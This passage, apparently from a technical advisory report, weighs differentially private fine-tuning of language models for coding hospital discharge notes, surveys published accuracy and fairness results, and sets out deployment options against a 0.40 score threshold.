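Dufour and Duncan's membership attack used only simple features of the model's outputs, such as loss and confidence, and they reported its average success. They planted no canaries and didn't test extraction. Because the attack barely worked on the model without DP, it couldn't have shown much difference between ε = 2 and ε = 6. So their suggestion that adding noise matters more than the exact ε is unproven, and the AUC of 0.565 is no evidence that the unprotected model is safe.

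#### Only 50 codes

MIMIC-III contains thousands of codes, most of them rare. When Wang, Li and colleagues moved from the 50 most common codes to a much longer list, their 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.694 to 0.363 without DP. The drop would probably be larger with DP.

### Other results on clinical text

In the closest comparison, *Can large language models be privacy preserving and fair medical coders?* (2024), Dadsetan, Soleymani and colleagues also predicted the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III, but with larger models already trained on medical text. At ε = 9.97, Meditron, with seven billion parameters, scored 0.308, down from 0.673 without DP, and GatorTron scored 0.272, down from 0.736.

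Meditron did no better than Dufour and Duncan's small model did at ε = 6, but it trained on only 8,066 admissions, less than a fifth as many notes. Dadsetan and colleagues also updated the full weight matrices in batches of 32, which is a poor set-up for DP-SGD. Their experiment shows that a large medical model can't make up for few notes and small batches, but it is weak evidence against a large model trained with LoRA, large batches and 50,000 notes.

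DP also made the models less fair to women. The gap between men and women in recall, the share of true codes that a model finds, grew from 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points for Meditron and from 0 to 3.4 for GatorTron. DP's effect on ethnic groups depended on the model. GatorTron's F1 with DP ranged from 0.22 for Asian patients to 0.29 for White patients, while Meditron's was between 0.30 and 0.32 for all four groups.

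#### A much better result on radiology reports

Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, report almost no loss from DP. They trained models with 11 to 42 million parameters to identify 14 types of finding, such as pneumonia or a fracture, in chest X-ray reports. The best private model had a weighted F1 of 0.89 at ε = 10, compared with 0.90 for LoRA without DP and about 0.96 for full fine-tuning.

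The task is easier because another language model had produced the "correct" labels from the text of the reports. Weighted F1 also makes high scores much easier to get, because it counts correctly rejected labels. A model that never assigned a code to Dufour and Duncan's notes would score about 0.87 on it. The privacy guarantee is doubtful too, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues' noise formula depends only on ε. A valid calculation for DP-SGD must also include δ, the number of steps and the sampling rate.

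According to one paper, researchers usually consider a weighted F1 of 0.80 to 0.95 clinically usable for radiology reports. The hospital shouldn't apply that range to micro-F1.

#### Messages and conversations

Sorting short messages seems to lose less performance under DP than coding long notes. *Fed-XLM-R* reports 88.3% accuracy at ε = 1 in classifying messages for mental-health triage, compared with 92.0% without DP.

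Text generation can also keep much of the benefit of fine-tuning under DP. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), fine-tuning a medical chatbot lowered its perplexity from 37.3 to 20.0 without DP and to between 24.3 and 25.3 with it, which preserves about 70% of the improvement. But on medical questions with a fixed set of answers, the DP models tended to give the most common answer.

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies from across medical AI. In these studies, performance often stays acceptable at an ε of about 10, but an ε of about 1 often causes large losses, especially with small or varied datasets. Most of the evidence comes from images and very little from text. Dufour and Duncan's results fit the finding of large losses better than the finding of acceptable performance.

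### What to do if the threshold is 0.40

#### More data

At its limit of ε = 1.1, the hospital would need about 200,000 notes to get the noise as low as it is with 44,778 notes at ε = 6. Even MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from the same medical centre, has only 122,304 notes in the version that *Beyond ICD Codes* uses. With 200,000 notes, the hospital would probably still score only about 0.33, which is what the best pipeline reached with this amount of noise.

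Before asking other hospitals for notes, the hospital should train on a quarter, a half and all of a research collection, with the noise its ε limit requires. If the scores aren't on course to pass 0.40 with a realistic number of patients, it should drop the plan.

#### A larger or better-matched model

This is the most promising way to keep a meaningful guarantee. The teachers' scores are a reason to choose a larger model, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that well-matched pretraining helped most under strong privacy, though they worked with X-rays. Using whole notes and larger batches should also help. The hospital could start by fine-tuning a medical model of about eight billion parameters with LoRA.

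The model would have to score at least 0.40 on patients outside the training data, in several runs, with a patient-level ε of at most 4. It should also clearly beat both the fixed list and its own untuned version. No published result shows this is possible.

#### A model without DP, under strict access control

Ordinary fine-tuning passes 0.40 easily, and could reach about 0.7 if Wang, Li and colleagues' results carry over. To justify using it, the hospital would need to show that a strong attack with canaries reveals little when given the same access as users will have. The hospital should release only the codes, not their probabilities, keep the weights on its own machines and restrict who can query the model. It should also test DP-SGD with a little noise. If the audit shows that individual patients are exposed, only the access controls protect them, and the hospital should reject this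 option.

#### No deployment of a model trained on the notes

The hospital can still use a public model, but small ones code discharge notes poorly without training. The best score Wang, Li and colleagues got from an untuned model was 0.182, using a four-billion-parameter model with examples in the prompt.

Larger models do much better. In *KREL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o code 500 MIMIC-IV notes using the full set of more than 70,000 diagnosis codes. Untuned, it scored 0.31, about the same as the small private model at ε = 6, which had only 50 codes to choose from. It reached 0.39 with a procedure that extracts the diagnoses from the note, looks up candidate codes and checks each candidate against the note. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so current models can probably pass 0.40.

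The hospital may not have to send its notes to another company to have them coded. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), untuned models chose primary-care codes from a list of candidates. Llama 3.2 scored 0.05 with one billion parameters and 0.65 with three billion. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.84, slightly more than GPT-4o.

If a public model is not quite good enough, the hospital could fine-tune it on synthetic notes. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) describes a way to do this. The developers reduced real documents to abstract descriptions of structure and style, without patient details, and had a language model write new notes from those descriptions and a set of codes. The method has no DP guarantee. The developers also tested the fine-tuned model only on synthetic notes, so the hospital would have to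 repeat the test on real ones.

The hospital should try an untuned public model first, because this does not put patient privacy at risk and takes days instead of months. If neither that model nor any private model meets the 0.40 threshold, the clerks should keep coding the notes unless the unprotected model passes its audit.
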